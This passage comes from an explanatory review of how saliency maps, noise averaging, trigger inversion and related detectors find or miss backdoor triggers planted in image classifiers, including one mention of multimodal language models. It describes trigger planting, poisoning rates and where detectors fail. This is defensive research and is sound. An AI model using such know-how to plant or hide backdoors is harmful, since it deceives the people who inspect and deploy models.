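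The choice of layer mattered in *Explainability Matters*, a study of chest X-rays by Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021). They trained a DenseNet-121, an image classifier with many convolutional layers, to detect 14 diseases. As triggers, they added black squares one to four pixels wide to 40% of the training images. Even a single black pixel could reach an attack success rate of 100%. For one example X-ray, they compared Grad-CAM maps from the last convolutional layer and a middle layer after 1, 4 and 12 epochs (passes through the training data).

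At all three epochs, the bright area in the last layer's heat map moved from the lungs towards the breastbone, where the trigger was. The middle layer's heat map showed the trigger's location more precisely, especially after epochs 1 and 4. Nwadike and colleagues suggest that earlier layers are better at handling simple details, such as a few black pixels, and that the model was less overfitted at those epochs.

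An inspector normally receives only the finished model, so the clearest maps in this example might not be available. The shift was also easiest to see next to a map of the same X-ray without the trigger. A bright breastbone is not obviously wrong on a map of a chest X-ray, and Nwadike and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study triggers in places where a doctor would expect the model to look. Their maps and those of Xu and colleagues therefore support using heat maps to confirm a known trigger, but do not show how often either search would succeed.

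More recent work often uses attention maps, which show how much weight a model gives to different parts of its input. Unlike a gradient, attention does not have to vanish when small changes to the input stop affecting the output. According to *BackdoorIDS*, an active trigger takes nearly all of an image encoder's attention, while attention on clean images is more spread out. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) uses attention to locate triggers in poisoned training samples for language models that also accept images. Both apply to images that contain a trigger, but a concentrated attention map is not evidence that a gradient map of the same image would find the trigger.

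According to the 2025 survey by Abbasi and colleagues, tools that use saliency to find patches, such as SentiNet, are most useful alongside other checks rather than as guarantees on their own.

### When the inspector does not suspect the trigger

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the inspector doesn't know what to look for. They studied accidental shortcuts rather than attacks, but created them much as an attacker plants a trigger. In one experiment, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children in one age group, then trained a model to estimate bone age. They ran similar tests on knee X-rays and dog photographs, and with stripes or a blurred background in place of the tag.

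A model counted as relying on a signal if adding the signal moved more than 85% of images from other classes into the associated class. This percentage is the same measure as an attack success rate. In normal models, it was below 10% for every signal and class.

The maps were compared using structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look. Identical images score 1 and random ones score close to 0. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 were treated as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. The plain input gradient gave these scores for the tag.

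| Comparison | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map from a model that relies on the tag, compared with the tag's true location | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Map from a normal model given the same tagged images, compared with the tag's true location | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Maps from the two models on clean images, compared with each other | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The top row suggests that the gradient can mark a visible tag when the model relies on it, but the middle row shows that it also marks the tag when the model doesn't. On the dog photographs, the normal model's maps matched the tag's location slightly better than those of the model that relied on it. A tag highlighted in the map is therefore weak evidence that the tag affects the answer, which is a serious problem for anyone searching a suspicious image. All the methods struggled with the blurred background, even when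 the researchers knew about it.

The bottom row concerns clean-image search. Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that if the two models' maps look alike on clean images, the maps cannot reveal the shortcut. They concluded that none of the methods could reliably reveal an unknown signal. By their own scale, however, the two models' input-gradient maps were only weakly to moderately similar. But two normal models trained separately might differ just as much, and an inspector has no normal copy of the model for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations when the signal is unknown, and argues that some of them may be effective.

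Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed models from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). They warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. Among the rest, the median rating for a model that relied on such a signal was 4 without an explanation and 3 with heat maps averaged over noisy copies of the image. The normal model's median was 4 either way. The maps may have raised some doubt, but they did not lead people to reject the faulty model. The warning did not help participants use the maps, as warned participants also gave the faulty model a median rating of 3.

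To search for triggers using only clean images, Casper and colleagues replaced heat maps with methods that generate a pattern from scratch, including a version of trigger inversion. They showed the results to 1,000 people, who had to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. Averaged over the 12 trojans, people chose correctly no more than half the time with any single method, and no method worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole image.

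Casper and colleagues argue that methods that generate patterns do better than heat maps, even though they need no images containing the trigger. The comparison is indirect, because they scored heat maps by correlation and generated patterns by people's answers. The researchers also aimed the generating methods at the correct target class and gave participants a short list that always included the trigger. A real inspector would have neither advantage.

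## What does adding noise to the input change?

In the two-feature model, the heat map doesn't show the trigger because a very small change to the input isn't enough to flip the switch. Random noise makes larger changes. If some noisy copies of an image land close to the point where the switch flips, their gradients for the trigger will be large, and averaging the gradients over all the copies can reveal the trigger.

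### SmoothGrad

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced this kind of averaging in *SmoothGrad* to clean up speckled heat maps, not to find backdoors. They suspected that a score's derivative fluctuates sharply when the input changes slightly. To check, they gradually moved a photograph towards a slightly noisy copy that looked the same to a person. The model classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for the pixel they tracked changed considerably.

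SmoothGrad adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel, computes the gradient of the class score, repeats this $n$ times with fresh noise, and averages the results:

$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla y_c(x+\varepsilon_i),\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\tau^2 I).$$

The noise level $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Papers usually call it $\sigma$, but $\sigma$ is already the sigmoid in the two-feature model.

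Smilkov and colleagues tried SmoothGrad on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 noisy copies hardly changed them. Over 200 random images, they found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients or integrated gradients. They judged all of this by eye. They called a map coherent if it highlighted only the object, so a map that correctly marked a sticker in the corner would have counted as less coherent.

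They also recommend capping a map's values at about the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can make the rest look black. A 224-by-224 image has about 50,000 pixels, so the cap gives the brightest 500 or so the same value. A nine-pixel trigger could be far brighter than the object before capping and look the same as several hundred other pixels afterward, so an inspector should check the uncapped values too.

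### What the average measures

Suppose that a new model scores an image by averaging the original model's scores over all possible noisy copies, $y_\tau(x)=\mathbb E[y(x+\varepsilon)]$. With enough copies, SmoothGrad gives the gradient of this smoothed model:

$$\nabla y_\tau(x)=\mathbb E\big[\nabla y(x+\varepsilon)\big]=\frac{1}{\tau^2}\,\mathbb E\big[\varepsilon\,y(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

The first equality holds because shifting $x$ shifts every noisy copy by the same amount, so the derivative of the average is the average of the derivatives. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves it for locally Lipschitz scores, which can be steep but cannot jump.

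The last expression moves the derivative from the model onto the Gaussian distribution. It multiplies each copy's noise by that copy's score, so a pixel gets a high value if copies in which the noise brightened it tend to score higher. This still works if the score jumps, whereas averaging gradients fails because the gradient is zero on both sides of the jump and undefined at the jump itself.

A SmoothGrad map describes the smoothed model, which is different from the original. If noise makes the classifier stop recognising stop signs, the map describes a classifier that doesn't recognise them. The equalities also apply only to the expected map. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) explains that the map computed in practice is an average over a finite sample.

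### Signed gradients and magnitudes

The formula averages signed gradients, so a positive gradient in one noisy copy can cancel a negative one in another. People often take the absolute value of the average for display, as *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) does for CIFAR-10. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. They suggest that the sign of the gradient depends on context in ImageNet images. For example, a ball gives a negative gradient if it is dark on a bright background and a positive one if it is white on a dark background.

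*BayesGrad* (2018), a method for explaining graph networks, describes SmoothGrad as taking the magnitude of each noisy copy's gradient before averaging rather than after. Positive and negative gradients therefore can't cancel, and the result is no longer the gradient of the smoothed model.

For Srinivas and Fleuret's ripple, $0.001\sin(1000x)$, the result depends heavily on whether the inspector averages the slope before or after taking its magnitude. The slope is $\cos(1000x)$. Averaging the signed slope over noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 multiplies it by $e^{-50}$, so it effectively disappears. Averaging the magnitude gives about 0.64, and using more noisy copies does not reduce it.

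But signed averaging can also remove a real signal. Suppose a trigger needs a grey pixel, and either brightening or darkening that pixel breaks the trigger. In an image with the trigger, noise brightens and darkens the pixel equally often, so the slopes cancel and the signed average is zero. The average magnitude would show the pixel clearly. An inspector can compute both averages from the same noisy copies with almost no extra computation.

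### The two-feature model under noise

To see what noise does to the two-feature model, it helps to treat its switch as a sharp step that adds 10 to the score when $t$ exceeds 1 and adds nothing otherwise. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian and $\varphi$ is its density, the smoothed score and its trigger gradient are

$$y_\tau(s,t)=s+10\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-1}{\tau}\right),\qquad \frac{\partial y_\tau}{\partial t}=\frac{10}{\tau}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{t-1}{\tau}\right).$$

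The table gives the gradients for a clean image, where $t=0$. In the last column, the trigger has nine pixels, and each must pass the threshold before the switch flips.

| Noise level $\tau$ | Genuine feature | Single-threshold trigger | Each pixel of a nine-pixel trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.005 | about $10^{-38}$ |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | about $10^{-13}$ |
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 | about $10^{-6}$ |
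| 2 | 1 | 1.8 | about $10^{-4}$ |

The genuine feature's gradient stays at 1 because averaging over a straight line doesn't change its slope. The single-threshold trigger, which is invisible without noise, becomes more than twice as bright as the object. Its gradient peaks when the noise level equals the distance from $t$ to the threshold, then declines, because very strong noise turns the trigger on about half the time whatever the starting value of $t$.

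Fifty copies may not be enough to see this. In the original model, with its steep sigmoid, a copy's trigger gradient exceeds the object's only if noise moves $t$ to between about 0.74 and 1.26. At $\tau=0.5$ this happens in roughly three copies out of 50, and the average over the 50 has a standard error of about 0.8 around a true value of 1.1. At $\tau=0.25$ it happens in about one copy in 650, so a set of 50 will usually contain none. A map can therefore look stable after 50 copies only because the set includes none of these rare copies.

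The nine-pixel trigger is much harder to find. Changing one pixel matters only in copies where noise has already pushed the other eight over the threshold. At $\tau=0.5$, each passes with a probability of 0.023, so the gradient for one pixel is

$$\frac{10}{0.5}\,\varphi(2)\,\Phi(-2)^8\approx 1.08\times 0.023^8\approx 10^{-13}.$$

In a clean image, no noise level raises the gradient for a trigger pixel above 0.001. If the image contains the trigger, however, every $t$ starts at 2, and noise that disrupts any one trigger pixel turns the switch off. The gradient for each trigger pixel is then about 0.9 at $\tau=0.5$, nearly as bright as the object. For a trigger of this kind, noise helps an inspector who has a suspicious image far more than one who has only clean images.

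### Choosing the noise level

The noise has to be strong enough to reach the trigger's threshold, but if it is too strong, the model no longer responds to either the object or the trigger. In the preprint of *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, Sun and Kolter (2023) measured this in several backdoored classifiers, including Blind-P, an ImageNet model whose trigger is a pattern of nine pixels near the top left corner. They averaged the model's predictions over noisy copies, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. They also tried cleaning each copy with a denoiser, one step of a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise).

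| Noise level | Clean accuracy, no denoiser | Attack success, no denoiser | Clean accuracy, denoiser | Attack success, denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 99.3% | 69.3% | 99.3% |
| 0.12 | 33.4% | 99.8% | 66.1% | 99.4% |
| 0.25 | 2.8% | 94.9% | 63.1% | 87.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 40.1% | 57.7% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 4.7% | 47.1% | 0.1% |

Without the denoiser, noise of 0.25 almost completely stops the model from recognising objects but leaves the trigger working, which is what an inspector looking for the trigger would want. At higher noise levels, the denoiser restores the object and wipes out the trigger's nine pixels. Blind-P already misclassifies two-thirds of clean images at a noise level of 0.12, which is within the range Smilkov and colleagues recommend.

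An inspector without the trigger could measure only the clean-accuracy columns. The useful range of noise levels also varies between models, so there is no safe default. A practical approach is to try several levels and look for regions that appear at some of them but not in the plain gradient.

Strong noise also pushes pixels in the noisy copies outside the range that real images can have. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle in SmoothGrad maps, up to about 12.6% in almost every map, to these out-of-range copies. Averaging more copies doesn't remove this error, because the average converges to a result that includes it. Plain black or white stickers are especially prone to it because their pixels are already at the edge of the range, so half of the noise pushes them past it.

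### Predictions that noise does not change

Another way to use noise is to ignore the gradient and see whether the model's answer changes. Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, set out to test the idea that a model's decisions are especially unstable around images with a trigger, since such images still look like their original class. They made at least 250 noisy copies of each image, recorded the share $p_k$ that the model assigned to each class $k$, and computed the entropy

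$$W(x)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k.$$

This is zero when every copy gets the same answer and largest when the copies are spread evenly over the classes.

The idea was wrong, because on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, predictions were more stable around images with a working trigger than around clean images. The better a trigger worked, the more stable the predictions were, with correlations between $W$ and attack success of −0.58 on Fashion-MNIST and −0.77 on CIFAR-10. A pattern the network had not been trained on had no such effect.

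Grosse and colleagues then built a detector that compares how much $W$ varies across a batch of clean images with how much it varies across the same kind of batch with a pattern added. Its AUC for telling working triggers from unused patterns was 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST. However, they had deliberately stopped training the CIFAR-10 networks at about 60% accuracy. A network that is often wrong about clean images is probably less stable around them, which would make the triggers stand out more.

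The detector could not tell a planted trigger from one generated after training. Grosse and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to generate a pattern for every class, both in backdoored networks and in networks trained only on clean data. The detector flagged all of these patterns, and each made the network assign 100% of images to the pattern's class. Universal adversarial perturbations, which are patterns designed to cause errors on many images, made predictions less stable on CIFAR-10 and had no clear effect on Fashion-MNIST. Stability under noise therefore shows that a pattern controls the model, but not that an attacker planted it.

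If noise doesn't change the prediction, the score is probably fairly flat around the image, so a heat map made at that noise level may show very little. In the two-feature model with the full trigger present, noise of 0.25 almost never turns the switch off, and the smoothed gradient for the trigger is only 0.005. To make a strong trigger visible, an inspector has to add enough noise to break it in some of the copies.

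### SmoothInv

Sun and Kolter turned the smoothed gradient into a form of trigger inversion called SmoothInv. It starts from one clean image and a chosen target class:

1. Start with a pattern $p$ that is zero everywhere.
2. Add $p$ to the clean image and make 40 noisy copies of the result. Cleaning the copies with the denoiser is optional.
3. Average the model's probabilities over the copies. This average, $G(x+p)$, is the prediction of the smoothed classifier.
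4. Compute the gradient of $-\log G(x+p)$ for the target class with respect to $p$.
5. Rescale the gradient to a fixed length and move $p$ a short step in the direction that makes the target class more likely.
6. If the overall size of $p$ exceeds a limit, scale it back.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until there have been 400 steps.

The size in step 6 is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Sun and Kolter used limits of 5 and 10.

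Without the denoiser, the first step follows a SmoothGrad map of the clean image, computed from the target class's probability instead of its logit. Later steps follow new maps as the pattern grows. Sun and Kolter's PlainAdv baseline runs the same search without noise, so comparing the two shows what the noise adds.

They tested four backdoored classifiers. The TrojAI model has 38 classes and a polygon trigger of 1,126 pixels. HTBA, named after the hidden-trigger attack that produced it, has two classes and a 30×30-pixel coloured square as its trigger. Blind-P has a nine-pixel trigger, and Blind-S has a single-pixel trigger. The table shows how often each pattern made the classifier assign other clean images to the target class, averaged over ten starting images.

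| Pattern | TrojAI | HTBA | Blind-P | Blind-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | 100% | 54% | 99.3% | 79.7% |
| Neural Cleanse, one image | 12.2% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Search without noise | 36% | 54% | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| SmoothInv with denoiser | 72% | 83.2% | 92.1% | 93.9% |
| SmoothInv without denoiser | 88% | 88.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Adding noise helped in every case, most of all on the TrojAI model. Part of the gap may come from the number of attempts. For each starting image, Sun and Kolter ran SmoothInv with two size limits and four noise levels and reported the most successful pattern. The search without noise has no noise level to vary, so it had fewer attempts.

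The patterns also resembled the triggers in several ways. On Blind-P and Blind-S they appeared in the top left corner, on Blind-P even when the starting image was plain black or white. On the TrojAI model they were green, like the polygon trigger, and lay on the foreground object, where the attacker had placed the trigger during training. A heat map with these properties would be very useful, but the patterns took hundreds of steps to produce.

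HTBA is harder to interpret. The recovered pattern succeeded on 88.2% of images, but the planted square succeeded on only 54%, and a faithful copy should do about as well as the original. One possible explanation is that the pattern also contains genuine features of the target class. Sun and Kolter don't report this, but two details support it. SmoothInv limits the pattern's size but doesn't reward making it as small as possible, so the search can use whatever raises the target class's probability. HTBA also has only two classes, so weakening the evidence for one is enough to produce the other. Noise alone seems to do this. In the preprint, HTBA's clean accuracy falls from 95% to zero at a noise level of 0.25 without the denoiser, while the measured attack success rises to 100%. The model was probably assigning every noisy image to the target class, with or without the square.

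The results in the table also assume that the inspector knows the target class. To find it, Sun and Kolter generated a pattern for each class and tested it on other images. Only patterns for the true target class transferred well, which identified that class in all four models. But all four had backdoors, so the experiment doesn't show how often SmoothInv would produce an equally successful pattern from a clean model. Sun and Kolter left detection to future work.

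Sun and Kolter tried to defeat their own method, SmoothInv. One trigger was a 10×10-pixel block of random noise, which the denoiser erased completely. Without the denoiser, SmoothInv still recovered patterns that worked on 65% of images at a size limit of 10 and 91% at a limit of 20. They also retrained Blind-P to classify noisy images correctly even when they contained the trigger. This reduced the trigger's success rate on the smoothed classifier from 94.9% to 59.6%, but the recovered patterns still had an average success rate of 88.8% on the retrained model. Sun and Kolter say that SmoothInv doesn't apply to triggers that warp the whole image or change its colours with a filter.

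### Why SmoothInv can find a nine-pixel trigger

The search without noise reached 84.1% on Blind-P by following ordinary gradients, which would have been impossible if the network had responded only to all nine pixels together. This is the most direct evidence against the two-feature model with nine thresholds, which predicts that Blind-P's trigger is invisible from a clean image.

Real networks add up weighted evidence, so part of a trigger can have part of the effect. If each pixel contributed a ninth of the trigger's 10 points, its gradient would be 1.1 at any noise level, including zero. If instead the switch flipped when the average of the nine pixels passed 1, the gradient would be about $4\times10^{-8}$ at $\tau=0.5$. This is half a million times larger than with nine separate thresholds, but still too small for an inspector to see. Blind-P must therefore respond more gradually than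 a sharp step, at least for some patterns.

Noise also weakens the genuine features that compete with the trigger. The two-feature model doesn't show this, because its genuine feature keeps a gradient of 1 at every noise level, but Blind-P has almost stopped recognising objects at 0.25. Once the genuine features have little influence on the smoothed classifier, even a modest trigger gradient can determine the direction of the search. Each later step then brings the pattern closer to the region where the trigger's effect is strongest. Rescaling the gradient in step 5 keeps the search moving when the gradient is small, but it doesn't make the trigger brighter relative to the object.

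Finally, SmoothInv doesn't have to find those nine pixels, because any pattern that works will do, and there may be many. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, generated several effective alternative triggers for backdoored classifiers without knowing the planted one. SmoothInv's patterns for Blind-P resemble the original, with white pixels next to contrasting ones, but do not reproduce it. They could also be larger, since SmoothInv allows changes of up to 5 or 10, while the planted trigger changes an image by an average of 3.08 on the same measure.

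SmoothInv's success doesn't imply that a SmoothGrad map of a clean image would show the nine pixels. The map corresponds to the first of the search's 400 steps, and Sun and Kolter measured only the final result.

### Adding noise to the model instead

Noise can also go into the model's weights. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) describes two methods related to SmoothGrad that do this. NoiseGrad averages gradients over copies of the model with randomly altered weights, and FusionGrad alters both the weights and the image.

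Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, detect backdoors by adding noise to the model's neurons. They multiply each neuron's weights and bias by factors close to 1, and search for the factors that most increase the model's errors on clean images. A clean model's errors spread over the classes, but in a backdoored model some of the noise activates the neurons that the trigger uses, so the model assigns many images from other classes to the target class. The inspector doesn't need any images containing the trigger.

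Noise alone was unreliable, because results varied greatly from one search to the next. Xu and colleagues therefore added a step to set the genuine features aside. Let $g(x)$ be the model's internal features just before the final layer $f_L$, let $m$ be a mask with one value per feature, and let $\mathcal L$ be the classification loss. They choose the mask by minimising

$$\mathcal L\big(f_L(g(x)\odot m),y\big)-\mathcal L\big(f_L(g(x)\odot(1-m)),y\big)+\lambda|m|.$$

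The first term makes the kept features sufficient for the correct answer $y$. The second makes the remaining features bad at producing $y$, and the third keeps the mask small. BAN then removes the kept features from the noisy model and reports a backdoor if the model's predictions concentrate on one class.

Xu and colleagues tested BAN on CIFAR-10 models with three architectures and five kinds of attack, using 20 models for each combination and 60 clean ones. BAN averaged 97.2% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for the best alternative and 60.6% for Neural Cleanse, and it didn't flag any of the clean models. With one architecture, however, Neural Cleanse detected 19 of the 20 models whose trigger was a faint overlay on the whole image, while BAN detected 17.

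The mask worked least well for patch triggers, the simple stickers that an inspector might hope to see on a heat map. When Xu and colleagues ran a model with a patch trigger on only the supposedly leftover features, its loss on clean images was 0.26, close to the 0.21 it had with the kept features, so both sets still carried the information needed for the right answer. The separation was much cleaner for a model whose trigger slightly warped the image, with losses of 2.34 on the leftover features and 0.06 on the kept ones. BAN still caught 59 of the 60 models with patch triggers, so it doesn't seem to need a clean separation.

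BAN applies its mask to internal features and classifies the model as a whole, so unlike a saliency map, it doesn't show where the trigger is. An inspector could use it to decide whether to examine a model further, then use another method to find the pattern.

### Adding noise while generating a trigger

Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025), in *DISTIL*, use noise for yet another purpose, which is to keep a search for triggers from ending in meaningless patterns that happen to fool the model. DISTIL doesn't adjust pixels freely. It uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and turns it into an image over 50 steps. At each step, the gradient of the suspect classifier steers the image towards a possible target class and away from a source class:

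$$\nabla_x\log\frac{f(y_{\text{target}}\mid x)}{f(y_{\text{source}}\mid x)}.$$

DISTIL also adds fresh random noise at every step of its search. A pattern that works only for exact pixel values will tend to fail when the next noise is added, whereas a pattern that the model has learned to recognise should survive. SmoothGrad instead averages over many noisy copies of one image.

The search itself needs no clean images. To score a model, DISTIL adds the finished pattern to held-out images from the source class and measures how far the predictions shift to the target class. The highest score over all pairs of classes is the model's trojan score. Both this score and SmoothInv's test for the target class rely on the assumption that patterns transfer better in backdoored models than in clean ones.

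The comparison by Mirzaei and colleagues gives some idea of how well SmoothInv works as a detector. Over six rounds of TrojAI, SmoothInv averaged 68% accuracy in separating backdoored models from clean ones, while DISTIL averaged 81%. SmoothInv reached only 62% in round 4, the source of Sun and Kolter's TrojAI model. It also looked weaker at identifying the target class when tested on a larger set of models. On traffic-sign classifiers, it identified the right class 80% of the time when the trigger was a simple patch, but averaged only 47% over 11 kinds of attack, compared with 73% for DISTIL.

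K-Arm, an earlier inversion method, beat DISTIL in three of the six TrojAI rounds, with 91% against 83% in the first. For object detectors, which locate and name things in an image, DISTIL reached only 64%.

Mirzaei and colleagues also reran DISTIL without the added noise. Average accuracy over the six rounds fell from 81.5% to 78.6%, with a drop in every round. Replacing the diffusion model with a direct search over pixels lowered accuracy far more, from 83.7% to 65.9% in a version that kept the noise and also used clean images.

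## What does combining maps over many images and classes add?

SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of one picture, so the object stays in the same place in every copy. Across different pictures, a stop sign may be on the left of one and on the right of the next, and the genuine features on the heat maps move with it. If the attacker always pasted the sticker in the bottom right corner, the network may have learned to respond to it only there, and any response to that corner will stay in the same place across maps. An average over many maps should then blur the objects and keep the trigger.

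### How much averaging can help

Suppose a genuine feature has a brightness of 1 on the heat map wherever it appears, and that it covers any given pixel in 10% of images. The pixel's brightness then has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1\times0.9}=0.3$. Suppose also that the trigger adds 0.3 to the pixels at a fixed location in every map, even though the images are clean. In a single map, the trigger stands out by only one standard deviation. On a 224-by-224 image, the genuine feature covers about 5,000 pixels, all brighter than the trigger.

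In the mean of $n$ maps, the trigger still adds 0.3, but the standard deviation of the genuine feature's contribution falls to $0.3/\sqrt n$. The trigger therefore stands out by

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3/\sqrt n}=\sqrt n$$

standard deviations, which is 10 for 100 images. Its pixels now have an average brightness of about 0.4, compared with about 0.1 everywhere else, so the trigger is the brightest part of the map.

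This advantage disappears if the objects are always centred. A pixel in the middle of the image then has a brightness of 1 in every map, and so in the mean, while a trigger in the corner stays at 0.3. Many photo collections fall somewhere in between, with objects more common near the middle. If the pixels' long-run averages differ with a standard deviation of 0.1, the trigger can't stand out from the others by more than 3 standard deviations, however many images the inspector adds.

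The advantage also disappears if the trigger's position varies. Suppose the attacker pastes it at random in one of 100 positions, and this spreads the network's response evenly, leaving 0.003 at each. The inspector would need a million images instead of 100 to get back to 10 standard deviations. If the network instead responds at full strength in every position, the whole map brightens and no position stands out.

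The most doubtful assumption is that clean images show the trigger at 0.3. In the two-feature model, a clean image gives the trigger a gradient of about 0.0000004, and an inspector would need to average roughly 500 billion images to make it stand out by one standard deviation. Averaging can only strengthen a signal already in the individual maps. Feature leakage might supply such a signal, and Sun and Kolter's noise-free search suggests that some real networks respond more gradually than the two-feature model does.

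Averaging also has a close connection to trigger inversion. Let $p$ be a pattern that the inspector adds to every image. Then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla y_c(x_i)=\nabla_p\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_c(x_i+p)\right]_{p=0}.$$

The left side is the average signed heat map, and the right side is the first step of a search for one pattern that raises the score on the whole batch.

### Comparing classes

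Comparing classes is one way to avoid the problem of centred objects, because each class has its own map of the same image and the object is in the same place in all of them. Huang and colleagues' detector, NeuronInspect, looks for a class whose maps differ from the rest.

For each class, NeuronInspect computes the gradient of the logit on several clean images. It discards negative gradients during the backward pass, to concentrate on pixels that would raise the score. If the discarding happens at every layer, as the description suggests, the method resembles guided backpropagation, which failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. NeuronInspect then calculates three scores from a class's maps:

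$$f_{\text{sparse}}=\sum_{i,j}|M_{ij}|,\qquad f_{\text{smooth}}=\|\nabla^2M\|_1,\qquad f_{\text{persistent}}=\|T(M_1)\oplus\cdots\oplus T(M_k)\|_1.$$

The sparseness score adds up the brightness of a map. The smoothness score applies a Laplacian filter, which responds to abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, so a smooth map gets a low value. The persistence score uses a threshold, $T$, to turn each map black and white, then compares the results across images with exclusive-or, $\oplus$. Huang and colleagues expect the target class to have low values on all three, because a typical trigger is small, compact and in the same place in every image.

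NeuronInspect combines each class's scores in a weighted sum and looks for a class with an unusually low total. It computes the median total over all classes and the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the totals from that median. A class's anomaly index is the distance of its total from the median, divided by the median absolute deviation. NeuronInspect reports a class as a likely target if its total is below the median and its index is above 2.

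The published formulas leave some doubt about what these scores measure. For two maps, exclusive-or gives 1 when only one of them marks a pixel, so the persistence score counts disagreements. For more than two, it gives 1 whenever an odd number of maps mark the pixel, so the score would no longer measure agreement. Three identical maps would get a penalty at every marked pixel, while four would get a perfect score of zero. Huang and colleagues may have compared the maps in pairs, but they do not say so.

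Huang and colleagues also call the target's map "sparse" in one passage and "least sparse" in another. Since the outlier test looks for low totals, "least sparse" presumably means the lowest sparseness score. But a map can score low without concentrating on a few pixels. Dimming a whole map lowers its sparseness and smoothness scores, and a set of completely black maps would get zero on all three scores, the lowest possible result. Unless they rescaled the maps first, which they don't mention, NeuronInspect could flag a class because its maps are faint rather than because they show a trigger.

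The detector worked well in the NeuronInspect paper's tests on handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). Patch triggers gave the target class an anomaly index of 3.64 to 6.67 in four MNIST models and 3.04 to 4.03 in 20 GTSRB models. NeuronInspect flagged the right class and no other in all 20 GTSRB models. Neural Cleanse did so in 11, took about ten times as long, and found nothing in the four models with the largest patches (14 pixels wide). NeuronInspect's index also stayed fairly high when the attacker used a trigger in each corner of the image. A translucent trigger covering the whole image gave an index of 2.24, just above the cut-off.

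Huang and colleagues report only one clean model for each dataset, so there is much less evidence about false alarms. The highest index was 1.77 for the clean digit model and 1.34 for the clean traffic-sign model. Even a detector that wrongly flagged 78% of clean models would pass both about one time in 20.

The cut-off of 2 is also low for a test of many classes at once. If the scores of a clean model's classes were independent and normally distributed, and the index counted standard deviations, at least one class would cross the cut-off in about 21% of clean models with 10 classes and 63% of those with 43 classes, the number in GTSRB. Real scores may have a shorter tail on the low side, but two clean models are too few to tell.

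Digits and traffic signs are roughly centred in these datasets, so the blurring of moving objects is unlikely to explain the results. The comparison between classes is a more plausible explanation, although some scores worked better than others. In an ablation on a traffic-sign model with a backdoor only in class 20, the score combining sparseness, smoothness and persistence flagged class 20 alone, with an index of 4.03. Sparseness alone (1.73) and smoothness alone (1.36) were too low to flag any class. Persistence alone reached 2.9 but flagged classes 26 and 12 as well as 20. When Huang and colleagues measured persistence with the mean squared difference between maps instead of exclusive-or, it flagged classes 20 and 26, and when they used structural similarity, it flagged none.

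Another concern is how to set the weights. Persistence counted ten times as much as smoothness for traffic signs, but the two counted equally for digits. Huang and colleagues give no rule for choosing the weights, and an inspector with one unfamiliar model has no known backdoor to tune them on. The results also measure only whether NeuronInspect identifies the right class, not whether the bright part of that class's map coincides with the trigger, so the inspector would still have to find the pattern.

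### Maps that do not belong to any image

Akhtar and Jalwana propose input-agnostic saliency mapping, which replaces maps of individual images with one picture that summarises what the model associates with a class. They object mainly that ordinary maps may depend only weakly on the classifier. In their hypothetical example, a model makes very different predictions for a photograph of a panda on a chair and one of a queen on a throne, but if the silhouettes are similar, a saliency method may produce nearly the same map for both.

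The model may really rely on the central figure in both photographs, so the example doesn't show that the method is wrong. The other objection, that a map of one image cannot mark a trigger absent from that image, matters more to an inspector who has only clean images.

To make an input-agnostic map, Akhtar and Jalwana accumulate gradients over many images:

1. Start with a pattern $\nu$ that is completely black.
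2. Draw 128 images, subtract $\nu$ from each, and clip any pixel values that fall outside the valid range.
3. For each image, compute the gradient of the classification loss for the chosen class, then average these gradients over the batch.
4. Update running averages of the gradient and its square, and use their ratio to set the next step. A pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign gets a larger step than one whose gradient keeps reversing.
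5. Try the step in both directions and keep the one that moves the images further towards the chosen class.
6. If the overall size of $\nu$ exceeds 30, scale it back.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for 650 iterations.

A cleaning stage then runs for 150 iterations. It passes the pattern through the network and penalises the parts to which the convolutional layers respond weakly. Akhtar and Jalwana alternate between the two stages twice.

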